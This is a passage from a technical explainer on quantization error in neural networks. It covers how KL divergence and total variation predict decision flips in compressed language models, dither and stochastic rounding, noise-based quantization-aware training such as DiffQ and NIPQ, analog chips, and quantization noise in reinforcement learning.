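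The margin is more useful than the normal distribution. Ranking decisions by margin alone separated flips from non-flips with an AUROC of 0.927, and the formula cannot improve on this because it ranks a given model's decisions in the same order. Counting flips on 200 problems predicted the flip rate on more data of the same kind with an average error of 1.0 points, compared with 2.4 for the formula. The formula did better than counting on a different kind of data, where the margins had changed. But a logistic curve fitted to the margins did about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the noise matters little.

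The effect of a flip depends on how people use the decision. Shewale and colleagues had the 1-billion-parameter Llama model choose the best of 64 solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems, before and after NF4 quantization. The quantized model chose a different solution for 50.3% of the problems, though nearly a third of these involved tied scores. The final answer differed for only 4.5% of the problems, because many of the 64 solutions reached the same answer.

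### From KL divergence to flips

The same reasoning applies when a language model predicts the next token. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) compared 19 models with 802 altered copies. The alterations included RTN, GPTQ, AWQ, pruning (setting weights to zero), removing layers, quantizing the cache of attention keys and values, and adding Gaussian noise to the weights. Each copy processes the same text as its original, and a flip is a position where their most likely next tokens differ.

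If an error shifts the model's token scores by small amounts proportional to δ, the margin between the top two tokens also shifts in proportion to δ. The KL divergence is approximately half the variance of the score shifts, weighted by the original probabilities, so it grows with δ². Flips grow with the size of the margin shift, as in the formula above, so they grow with the square root of the KL divergence.

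For example, suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, so their log-probabilities differ by 0.41. The table shows what happens as an error reduces that difference.

| Reduction in margin | New probabilities | Total variation | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.576, 0.424 | 0.024 | 0.0012 |
| 0.2 | 0.551, 0.449 | 0.049 | 0.0049 |

Doubling the shift doubles the total variation and quadruples the KL divergence. The top token changes once the shift exceeds 0.41.

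Felicio found that flips grew roughly with the square root of KL divergence when the model and the text stayed the same. The relationship held up to a divergence of about 0.25, a range that includes 5- to 8-bit models and most 4-bit models. As a result, a large cut in KL divergence can bring a proportionally smaller cut in flips. Training Gemma 3 models to tolerate quantization reduced their KL divergence to 29–57% of its level under ordinary quantization, but reduced flips only to 55–77%.

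At the same KL divergence, the number of flips can differ by a factor of up to four between models or texts. This is mainly because KL divergence is averaged over tokens, while the expected number of flips roughly follows the average of the square roots of the tokens' divergences. If every token has a divergence of 0.04, the average square root is 0.2. If a quarter of the tokens have a divergence of 0.16 and the rest have none, the average divergence is still 0.04, but the average square root is only 0.1, so one would expect about half as many flips. Mathematical solutions resemble the second case, since the model is nearly certain of most of their tokens.

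Total variation avoids this problem because it grows in proportion to the shift at every token. The ratio of flips to total variation had a median of 1.05 across the 802 copies, and 95% of the ratios were between 0.89 and 1.29. So a total variation of 3% means that about 3% of the top choices change.

The noise model gives a ratio near 1 when only two tokens compete. Let ρ be the share of positions per unit of margin near zero. If shifts in both directions are equally common, the share of positions that flip is ½ρ times the average size of the shift. The total variation at each position is the size of the shift multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is the top token's probability. The integral of p(1 − p) over all margins from zero upwards is exactly ½. If the margins are spread evenly, the average total variation is therefore also ½ρ times the average size of the shift, and the ratio is 1.

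Real margins are unevenly spread, and other tokens also gain and lose probability. Felicio found that these two effects largely offset each other. The ratio is not mathematically guaranteed, though, and it fell to 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo-12B in a later test on computer code.

### Do compressed models flip like noisy ones?

The copies with Gaussian noise in their weights served as a control. For a given KL divergence, the other methods shifted the margins between the top two tokens 0.915 to 1.005 times as much as the noise did. They also reduced close margins about as often as they increased them (the median share reduced was 50.4%). Most compression errors are therefore neither concentrated in the directions that change the model's choice nor unusually small in them.

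Felicio found two exceptions, layer removal and cache quantization, which both shifted margins less than the noise did. Layer removal also caused about 6% fewer flips than other methods at the same KL divergence.

Unlike matched noise, this control equalises the change in the model's predictions rather than the size of the weight error. Noise as large as the rounding error may move the predictions further than rounding does, as in several of the earlier tests. Once the predictions have moved a given distance, though, the number of flips hardly depends on what moved them.

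At 2 bits, the square-root law no longer holds because 94% to 100% of the top choices flip. The flip rate can hardly increase from there, while KL divergence has no upper limit. Total variation, like the flip rate, cannot exceed 1, and its ratio to flips stayed within 25% of its usual value.

### As many flips, but different ones

Two models can change the same number of answers but differ greatly in accuracy. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B, with nearly the same flip rate and a KL divergence of 0.10 on GSM8K. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, which also takes the activations into account, raised it by 4.8. Neither method is quantization, and this is a single model, but the example shows that the flip rate alone doesn't determine how accuracy changes. A flip can ruin the solution if it changes a digit, but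 it is harmless if it only replaces one synonym with another.

The noise model helps identify which answers are at risk of changing. Dutta and colleagues found that different quantizers tend to change the answers to the same low-margin questions. Independent draws of noise would also do this, since the margins come from the original model. But as in Kaya's tests of refusal, the noise model cannot predict which way a particular quantized model will move.

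Shewale and colleagues used a separate model to write persuasive but wrong solutions to 1,260 mathematics problems, then tested whether reward models scored them above a correct solution. In one family of reward models, NF4 led to more wrong choices, with 73 changing from correct to wrong and 35 from wrong to correct. In a second family, it led to fewer, with 13 changing from correct to wrong and 41 from wrong to correct.

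### Two standards of losslessness

Helcig and colleagues define two standards for whether a quantized model is equivalent to the original, one based on benchmark scores and the other on individual choices. A model is task-lossless if its benchmark accuracy stays within the variation of about 1% that random sampling causes in the original. It is distribution-lossless if its expected acceptance rate is at least 99%.

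The expected acceptance rate is the average overlap that they also used to compare ways of allocating bits among layers:

expected acceptance rate = average of Σ min(p, q) = 1 − total variation,

where p and q are the probabilities that the original and the quantized model give to each token. If the original gives two tokens 0.60 and 0.40 and the quantized model gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the overlap is 0.55 + 0.40 = 0.95.

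This is the highest possible chance that the two models pick the same token when their random draws are coordinated. With independent draws, even two identical copies of the original model in this example would agree only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²).

The name comes from speculative decoding, in which a fast model drafts tokens and a slower one accepts or rejects them. With random sampling, the chance of acceptance at each position is exactly this overlap. Felicio tested whether the overlap also predicts acceptance when the slower model accepts only its own top choice. In software used to serve models, the predictions were off by an average of 1.1% to 2.4%.

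Helcig and colleagues found that quantization could be task-lossless at as little as 3.3 bits per weight, depending on the model, but needed 5 to 6 bits to be distribution-lossless. The thresholds differ because answers that change from right to wrong can be offset in a benchmark score by answers that change from wrong to right. Going from 5.5 bits to 3.3 makes the quantization step about five times as large, so total variation should rise from 1% to roughly 5%. About one in twenty top choices would then differ from the original model's, but the score could stay almost the same if the two kinds of change were about equally common.

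The type of grid also affects individual choices more than scores. At 4 bits on Llama-3.1-8B, a symmetric grid, which has wider steps, flipped up to three times as many tokens as an offset grid where the original model was most confident. The flip formula predicts this pattern. If σ grows by 20%, the chance of a flip rises by only a tenth, from 31% to 34%, when the margin was initially half of σ. It more than quadruples, from 0.13% to 0.62%, when the margin was initially 3σ. Such flips are still rare, so they barely change average benchmark scores.

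Even the stricter standard allows many differences in longer texts. If each token had an independent 1% chance of differing, a 100-token answer would match the original's completely only 37% of the time. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because Felicio found that disagreements tend to cluster.

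## What happens when randomness is added on purpose?

Ordinary rounding is deterministic, so the noise model can only approximate it, but engineers can also add real randomness. Adding the right noise before rounding makes the error uniform and independent of the value, for any step size. Training with added noise instead of rounding produces a network that tolerates errors about as large as that noise, whether or not the real errors are random.

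### Dither on one number

Dither is random noise added to a value before rounding. In the subtractive version, the computer draws a number U evenly from −Δ/2 to Δ/2, adds it to the value x, rounds the sum, and then subtracts the same U:

x̂ = Q(x + U) − U.

Suppose x lies 0.3 of a step above the level 0. RTN always rounds it to 0, an error of −0.3 steps. With dither, the error depends on the random draw U. If U is 0.1, the sum x + U is 0.4, which rounds to 0. Subtracting U leaves −0.1, an error of −0.4. If U is 0.4, the sum is 0.7, which rounds to 1. Subtracting U leaves 0.6, an error of +0.3.

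For draws from −0.5 to 0.2, the result rounds to 0 and the error runs from +0.2 down to −0.5. For draws from 0.2 to 0.5, the result rounds to 1 and the error runs from +0.5 down to +0.2. Together, these errors cover the range from −0.5 to +0.5 evenly. A different x would change the draw at which the rounding switches levels, but the errors would still cover the same range evenly, so the error is independent of x.

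Leonard Schuchman published the general condition in 1964. It is closely related to Sripad and Snyder's condition for a uniform error, which requires the characteristic function of the values to be zero at every non-zero multiple of 2π/Δ. If the dither is independent of the values, the characteristic function of their sum is the product of their characteristic functions, so it is zero wherever the dither's is zero. For uniform dither, that function is sin(uΔ/2)/(uΔ/2), which is zero at exactly the required points, so the sum meets Sripad and Snyder's condition whatever the distribution of the values.

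Gaussian dither never meets the condition exactly. If its variance is Δ²/12, the same as uniform dither's, the average error still depends on the value being quantized and can reach 0.06 of a step.

### Stochastic rounding

If the computer leaves out the final subtraction, the result is stochastic rounding. The value 0.3 then becomes 0 with 70% probability and 1 with 30% probability. The average is 0.3, so the method is unbiased, but individual errors are larger, at −0.3 or +0.7. The table compares the three methods, in units of Δ and Δ².

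| Method | Average error at 0.3 | Mean square error at 0.3 | Mean square error over all positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTN | −0.3 | 0.09 | 0.083 |
| Stochastic rounding | 0 | 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 | 0.167 |
| Subtractive dither | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 |

At this value, RTN's squared error comes entirely from bias, while stochastic rounding's comes entirely from variance. If 100 weights were each 0.3 of a step above a level and multiplied equal activations, RTN's errors would add up to −30 steps. Under stochastic rounding, the total would average zero with a standard deviation of 4.6 steps. Dither would lower the standard deviation to 2.9 steps.

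Real weights lie at all positions between levels, so RTN's errors mostly cancel. Stochastic rounding doubles the error variance for little benefit, which is why it raised the loss more than RTN did in the earlier tests on rotated activations. Its error also still depends partly on the value being rounded, since a value on a level has no error, while one midway between two levels has an error variance of Δ²/4.

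Stochastic rounding is more useful when a computer rounds the same weight repeatedly, as in low-precision training. If each update is a hundredth of a step, RTN discards them all. Stochastic rounding moves the weight by a whole step about once in a hundred updates, so the average change is correct.

Subtractive dither looks better than both, but the computer has to store or regenerate every U. The results also no longer lie on the grid, so a chip cannot multiply them directly with fast low-bit arithmetic.

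### A random rotation does not remove bias

Several quantizers use a random rotation, which also makes errors look more like noise. *HyperQuant* compares rotation with dither on the cache of attention keys and values. It rounds eight numbers at a time to the nearest point of a lattice, an eight-dimensional version of an evenly spaced grid.

Suppose a key is (1.3, 0.4) and the grid has a step of 1. A 45-degree rotation turns the key into (0.64, 1.20), which rounds to (1, 1) and rotates back to (1.41, 0). A query of (1, 1) should give an attention score of 1.3 + 0.4 = 1.7, but the rounded key gives 1.41. On a fine grid, the errors from different rotations would average out to nearly zero, but a deployed model uses one fixed rotation per layer, so this key produces the same error every time. If fresh dither were added before each rounding, the average score would be exactly 1.7.

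A common test can miss this bias because it averages the error in the score over many random queries and keys. If the queries average to zero, the result is close to zero for any quantizer, with or without rotation. The rotation does make the error roughly equal in size in every direction.

The researchers tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a 2-bit cache and unquantized weights. All versions included a Hadamard rotation, and some added a second random one. The table shows the perplexity of each version. The original model's perplexity is 7.161.

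| Additional rotation | Without dither | With dither |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.089 | 9.622 |
| Random signs | 9.896 | 9.706 |
| Fully random | 9.557 | 9.685 |

Dither removed the measured bias in all three cases, but it lowered perplexity in only two. The fully random rotation without dither had the lowest perplexity, although it still had a bias. At 4 bits, the perplexities of all six versions were within 0.014 of one another.

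In theory, the three dithered versions should do about equally well, because the dithered error already has the same variance in every direction, which a rotation cannot change. But their perplexities differ by up to 0.084, which gives a rough idea of the variation due to chance. The best version beats them by only 0.065 to 0.149, so its lead may be partly due to chance.

Removing the bias may also do little to help. A model quantizes each key once, when storing it, so all later queries are scored against the same draw of the dither. Unbiased scores also don't guarantee unbiased attention, because softmax exponentiates them. An error of +0.5 multiplies a key's weight by 1.65 before normalisation and an error of −0.5 multiplies it by 0.61, so the average factor is 1.13 rather than 1. *HyperQuant* leaves dither off by default.

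Dither may matter more when the error is larger. When the researchers also converted the numbers to MXFP4, dither lowered perplexity from about 18 to 13.61 according to their table, but by only 0.33 according to their text. With NVFP4, dither changed perplexity by only 0.05.

### Training through a rounding step

Quantization-aware training exposes a network to quantization during training so that its weights can adapt. But training relies on gradients, and the gradient of rounding is zero almost everywhere, because a small change in a weight usually leaves the rounded weight unchanged.

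The usual solution is the straight-through estimator (STE). It computes the loss with the rounded weights, but treats rounding as the identity when computing gradients, as though ∂Q(w)/∂w were 1.

Défossez, Adi and Synnaeve (2021), in *Differentiable Model Compression via Pseudo Quantization Noise*, use a single weight to show what can go wrong. The weight is rounded to a 4-bit grid from 0 to 1, with a step of 1/15. Its ideal value is 0.11, which lies between the levels 0.067 and 0.133, closer to 0.133. The loss is half the squared difference between the rounded weight and 0.11, and the learning rate is 0.5.

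The weight starts at 0.11, which rounds to 0.133. That is too high, so the first update lowers the weight to 0.098. This rounds to 0.067, which is too low, so the next update raises the weight to 0.120. The weight keeps crossing the rounding boundary at 0.1. A lower learning rate makes the movements smaller but does not stop the rounded weight from switching levels.

The upward and downward updates balance only if the rounded weight spends 65% of the time on the upper level. Its average over time is then exactly 0.11, so the oscillation resembles stochastic rounding spread over many training steps. But if training stops at an arbitrary moment, there is a 35% chance that the weight is on the lower level, which is farther from 0.11.

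### Noise in place of rounding

Défossez and colleagues avoid this with a method called DiffQ. During training it does not round at all, but adds random noise, known as pseudo-quantization noise. For weights scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the basic formula is

Q̃(w, B) = w + (Δ/2) · U[−1, 1], with Δ = 1/(2^B − 1),

where B is the number of bits and U[−1, 1] is a fresh uniform random number. The noise has a variance of Δ²/12, as in Widrow's model, which Défossez and colleagues cite as their starting point. Actual rounding takes place only after training.

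In the example, the average gradient becomes w − 0.11, so the weight settles at 0.11 as the learning rate falls and then rounds to 0.133. The noise avoids a problem that STE causes, but in this example ordinary training followed by RTN would give the same result.

In a larger network, noise can help by changing which weights training finds. Shin, So and colleagues (2022) point out in *NIPQ* that noise favours weights where the trace of the Hessian is small, because the average damage it does is proportional to that trace.

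### How the noise makes bit width learnable

The formula for Δ also works for fractional bit widths. The step is 0.067 at 4 bits, 0.046 at 4.5 and 0.032 at 5, so the size of the noise changes smoothly with B. DiffQ can therefore compute a gradient for B and train it alongside the weights. It minimises

loss + λ · model size,

where λ determines how much accuracy to give up for a smaller model. Each group of weights, usually eight, has its own B, which starts at 8 bits and can normally range from 2 to 15. The size penalty pushes every B down, while the damage from noise pushes it up. One more bit removes roughly three quarters of that damage, so groups in steep directions keep more bits.

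After training, DiffQ rounds each B to a whole number, which can make the real error larger than the noise used in training. Rounding 2.5 bits down to 2, for instance, makes the error variance 2.4 times as large. To prepare the network for this, Défossez and colleagues replaced U[−1, 1] with Gaussian noise of variance 1, three times the variance of the uniform noise.

For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR-10 images, accuracy after rounding was 93.6% with Gaussian noise and 86.9% with uniform noise, at the same model size of 2.7 megabytes. The original network scored 95.3% and took up 42.7 megabytes. The two kinds of noise differed in both shape and variance, but the Gaussian noise's larger variance is the more likely explanation for the gap. In the language models that Gong and colleagues tested, Gaussian and uniform noise of equal size did about the same damage. Testing uniform noise with three times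 the variance, to match the Gaussian noise, would have settled the question.

Some language models use the same matrix to read in words and to predict them. Défossez and colleagues had to add the same noise in both places, because using different noise in each made the results significantly worse. Real rounding also produces identical errors in both places, so independent noise was a poor substitute for it here.

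### Does noise do better than real rounding?

Défossez and colleagues compared DiffQ with two methods that use STE. The simpler one stretches the grid from the smallest weight to the largest, while the other, LSQ, learns the step size. They trained a 16-layer language model on Wikipedia text and quantized its activations to 8 bits. The unquantized model had a perplexity of 18.1. With 4-bit weights, the simple STE method had 29.9 and LSQ 18.9, while DiffQ reached 18.6 with a slightly smaller model.

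DiffQ's advantage over LSQ is small and could come from its ability to vary the bit width. The table gives accuracy on the CIFAR-100 images when every weight is fixed at 2 bits, which removes that ability.

| Network | Unquantized | Simple STE | LSQ | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 68.1% | 10.9% | 64.9% | 17.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 77.9% | 58.7% | 77.5% | 66.6% |
| Wide ResNet | 76.2% | 46.5% | 40.9% | 72.8% |

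Noise did better than the simple STE method in all three networks, but LSQ, which had the advantage of starting from a trained network, did far better than noise in two of them. In Wide ResNet, LSQ reached only 56.5% even at 4 bits, compared with 75.5% for the simple method, which suggests that LSQ's training went wrong for some other reason. The grid and training procedure thus seem to matter at least as much as the choice between noise and rounding.

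Shin and colleagues then extended noise training to activations. Their method, NIPQ, clips values outside a learned range and adds noise only to those inside it. They prove that the gradients for the clipping limit and the bit width match those of real rounding if the noise follows the distribution of the real errors. But the training gradient multiplies each error by the slope of the loss at that value, so the gradients match only if the real errors also relate to those slopes in the same way as the noise, which the proof does not establish.

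They reported much better results than earlier mixed-precision methods. In 2023, however, Peters and colleagues wrote that there was "no concrete evidence that it outperforms hard quantization with STE". They used the noise model only to choose bit widths, and trained the weights with existing forms of quantization-aware training.

### Newer methods

Ahn and Yoo (2025), in *Gaussian Weight Sampling for Scalable, Efficient and Stable Pseudo-Quantization Training*, applied noise to language models throughout pretraining. They divide each weight matrix into blocks of 32 by 32 and compute

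ŵ = w + R · max|w| · 2^(1−b),

where max|w| is the largest absolute weight in the block and b is a learnable bit width. R is a rounded Gaussian variable with only five possible values. It is 0 about 72% of the time, ±1 about 28% of the time, and ±2 about 0.3% of the time.

This noise is very different from rounding error. At 4 bits, one unit of the noise is an eighth of the largest weight, close to RTN's step of a seventh. Most weights receive no noise, and the rest move by about a whole step or more, whereas RTN moves a weight by at most half a step. The variance is about 3.5 times that of uniform noise between −½ and ½.

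Ahn and Yoo chose this distribution because rounding in 16-bit floating point can erase small uniform noise when it is added to a large weight. Noise that is either zero or large avoids this. It is also quick to generate, and slowed training with the AdamW optimizer by 3.1% on average, compared with 22.3% for uniform noise.

Ahn and Yoo trained three models on 275 to 300 billion tokens each. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, ordinary 16-bit training went smoothly at one learning rate but broke down at another. Both kinds of noise reduced this instability, and Gaussian noise gave a lower loss than uniform noise throughout. Gaussian noise also improved a 134-million-parameter Llama 2 model, but a 1-billion-parameter one did slightly worse with it than with ordinary training. Ahn and Yoo suspect that the larger model's bit widths fell too low.

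They measured training loss with noisy 16-bit weights and infer that low-precision formats would be sufficient for these weights. But a model that tolerates this noise could still respond differently to actual rounding. The noise also improved stability, which suggests that it helps in ways unrelated to quantization.

In *GDNSQ*, Salishev and Akhremchik (2025) compute the loss with real rounding of weights and activations, and use STE for the gradients of both. They add randomness only to the gradient for the step size. That gradient should include each value's rounding error, measured in steps, but they replace the error with a coin flip between −½ and +½. The coin flip, too, has three times the variance of a uniform error. They start training at 10 bits and gradually lower the bit width.

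The tests covered only image classifiers. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 scored 92.64% with 4-bit weights and activations (W4A4), compared with 92.62% unquantized, and 91.36% at W2A2. On ImageNet, a much larger dataset, ResNet-18 fell from 71.93% to 69.50% at W4A4, about the same as the best earlier method in the comparison (69.56%). At W1A1 it scored 58.6%, below the 60.1% of a method designed for 1-bit networks.

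Other parts of the procedure were essential at W1A1. On CIFAR-10, lowering the bit width abruptly instead of gradually cut accuracy from 85.3% to 44.6%, and training failed altogether when the network did not learn from the unquantized network's outputs. The good results show that STE remains competitive with a suitable training procedure, but they do not show that random gradients are better, because Salishev and Akhremchik did not compare the coin flip with the real rounding errors.

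### Why inaccurate noise can still work

None of these three methods uses noise that matches rounding error closely, yet all three produce usable networks. The second-order formula for the loss explains how this is possible. Suppose the loss curves upwards or is flat in every direction. If d weights have errors with an average square of σ², the damage from independent noise averages ½σ² tr(H). The damage from any other error of that size, however carefully arranged, is at most d times as large:

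½eᵀHe ≤ ½dσ² tr(H).

Training with noise lowers the trace, which lowers this upper limit for every error, including a deterministic one. The limit is loose when d is large, so it does not guarantee that a particular rounding error will be harmless. But training with noise can make a network more resistant to rounding even if its rounding errors are neither uniform nor independent.

High accuracy after noise training is therefore evidence about the network's sensitivity, not about how the errors are distributed. Testing the errors themselves would require comparing real rounding with fresh noise of the same size in the trained network, as the matched-noise experiments did. Even if the two gave similar results, the finding might apply only to networks trained with noise, because that training could have made the network less sensitive in the directions where the effects of rounding and noise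 would otherwise differ.

A network trained with added noise also cannot learn to exploit the pattern of its own rounding errors, because the errors are different at every step. With STE, the loss is computed from the actual rounded weights, so training can find combinations whose errors cancel, which is also the aim of AdaRound. At very low bit widths, finding these combinations may matter more than avoiding oscillation. Défossez and colleagues themselves say that the noise assumption fails at 1 bit, where a single step spans the whole range of the weights.

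### Hardware with real noise

Analog chips combine physically random noise with rounding error. Analog in-memory computing stores weights as electrical conductances and multiplies them by activations inside the memory, which saves energy by moving less data. Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, list three sources of error: noisy inputs, converters with limited precision, and a finite number of conductance states. The last two are forms of quantization.

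Retraining a whole model for such a chip takes a lot of compute. Li and colleagues instead keep the original weights fixed and use LoRA, which trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. They train these matrices under the chip's errors, which affect the gradients and weight updates as well as the model's output. One of their techniques reshapes the inputs to reduce errors in multiplication, which improved training under noise for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B with two optimizers. Another accumulates small updates until they are large enough to change a conductance. Like stochastic rounding, this keeps small updates from being lost, but it does so without randomness.

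The way a model generates text also affects how much noise it tolerates. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary language models, which choose one token after another, with diffusion language models, which start with a masked sequence and refine it over several rounds. Neither kind was trained with noise. In tests on a cluster of 16 analog chips, the diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as the ordinary models. If those figures refer to the standard deviation, the gain equals roughly 0.5 to 1.5 bits of precision.

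Feng and colleagues' controls ruled out the possibility that the noise averages out over the rounds. They attribute the diffusion model's advantage to choosing tokens later. An ordinary model cannot revise a token once it has chosen it, so one mistake can lead to others, whereas a diffusion model can wait until more of the context is clear. The same amount of noise can therefore harm models differently even before any training to resist it.

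### Can quantization noise help a model explore?

In reinforcement learning, a language model tries different answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. If the model nearly always gives the same answer, it has little chance of finding a better one. Noise that makes its answers more varied could therefore help.

*QeRL* (2025) reports that quantization improved exploration in reinforcement learning, although it tends to do harm in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns from given answers. The method keeps the model's weights in NVFP4 and trains LoRA matrices on top. The quantized models did better than 16-bit models trained with LoRA and came close to models in which every weight was trainable. Training was also about 1.5 times as fast.

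A fixed quantization error can change how evenly the model spreads its probability across tokens, though it does not add randomness from one answer to the next. Suppose two tokens' scores differ by 2, which gives probabilities of 88% and 12% and an entropy of 0.37 nats. An error that reduces the difference to 1 raises the entropy to 0.58, while one that increases it to 3 lowers the entropy to 0.19. These average 0.39, slightly above the original. Random errors therefore make confident choices a little more varied on average, but a particular quantized model could become more or less varied.

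Quantization error is static, so *QeRL* adds further noise and adjusts it during training. Its gains over 16-bit training therefore combine the effects of rounding and the added noise. Adding the same total amount of noise to a 16-bit model would show whether rounding contributes anything beyond noise. Sampling from the 16-bit model at a higher temperature, which spreads the probability more evenly, would show whether any source of variety works equally well.

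A reinforcement-learning experiment in *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) casts some doubt on the exploration effect. Training in NVFP4 reached about the same average reward as 16-bit training, roughly 0.95, but entropy fell in both cases as the models settled on particular answers. Entropy rose only in a version with token-level importance sampling, starting after step 60. This technique reweights each token to correct for differences between the model that generated the answers and the model being trained.

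This does not test *QeRL* directly, because 16-bit or 8-bit versions of the model generated the answers, so the 4-bit error affected the training computation but not the sampling, where exploration takes place. Using different precisions for sampling and training can also cause problems, because the model then learns from answers it would have given with slightly different probabilities. *QUADS* (2026) treats NVFP4 error in reinforcement learning as a source of instability, and tries to align the error between sampling and training instead of using it for exploration.
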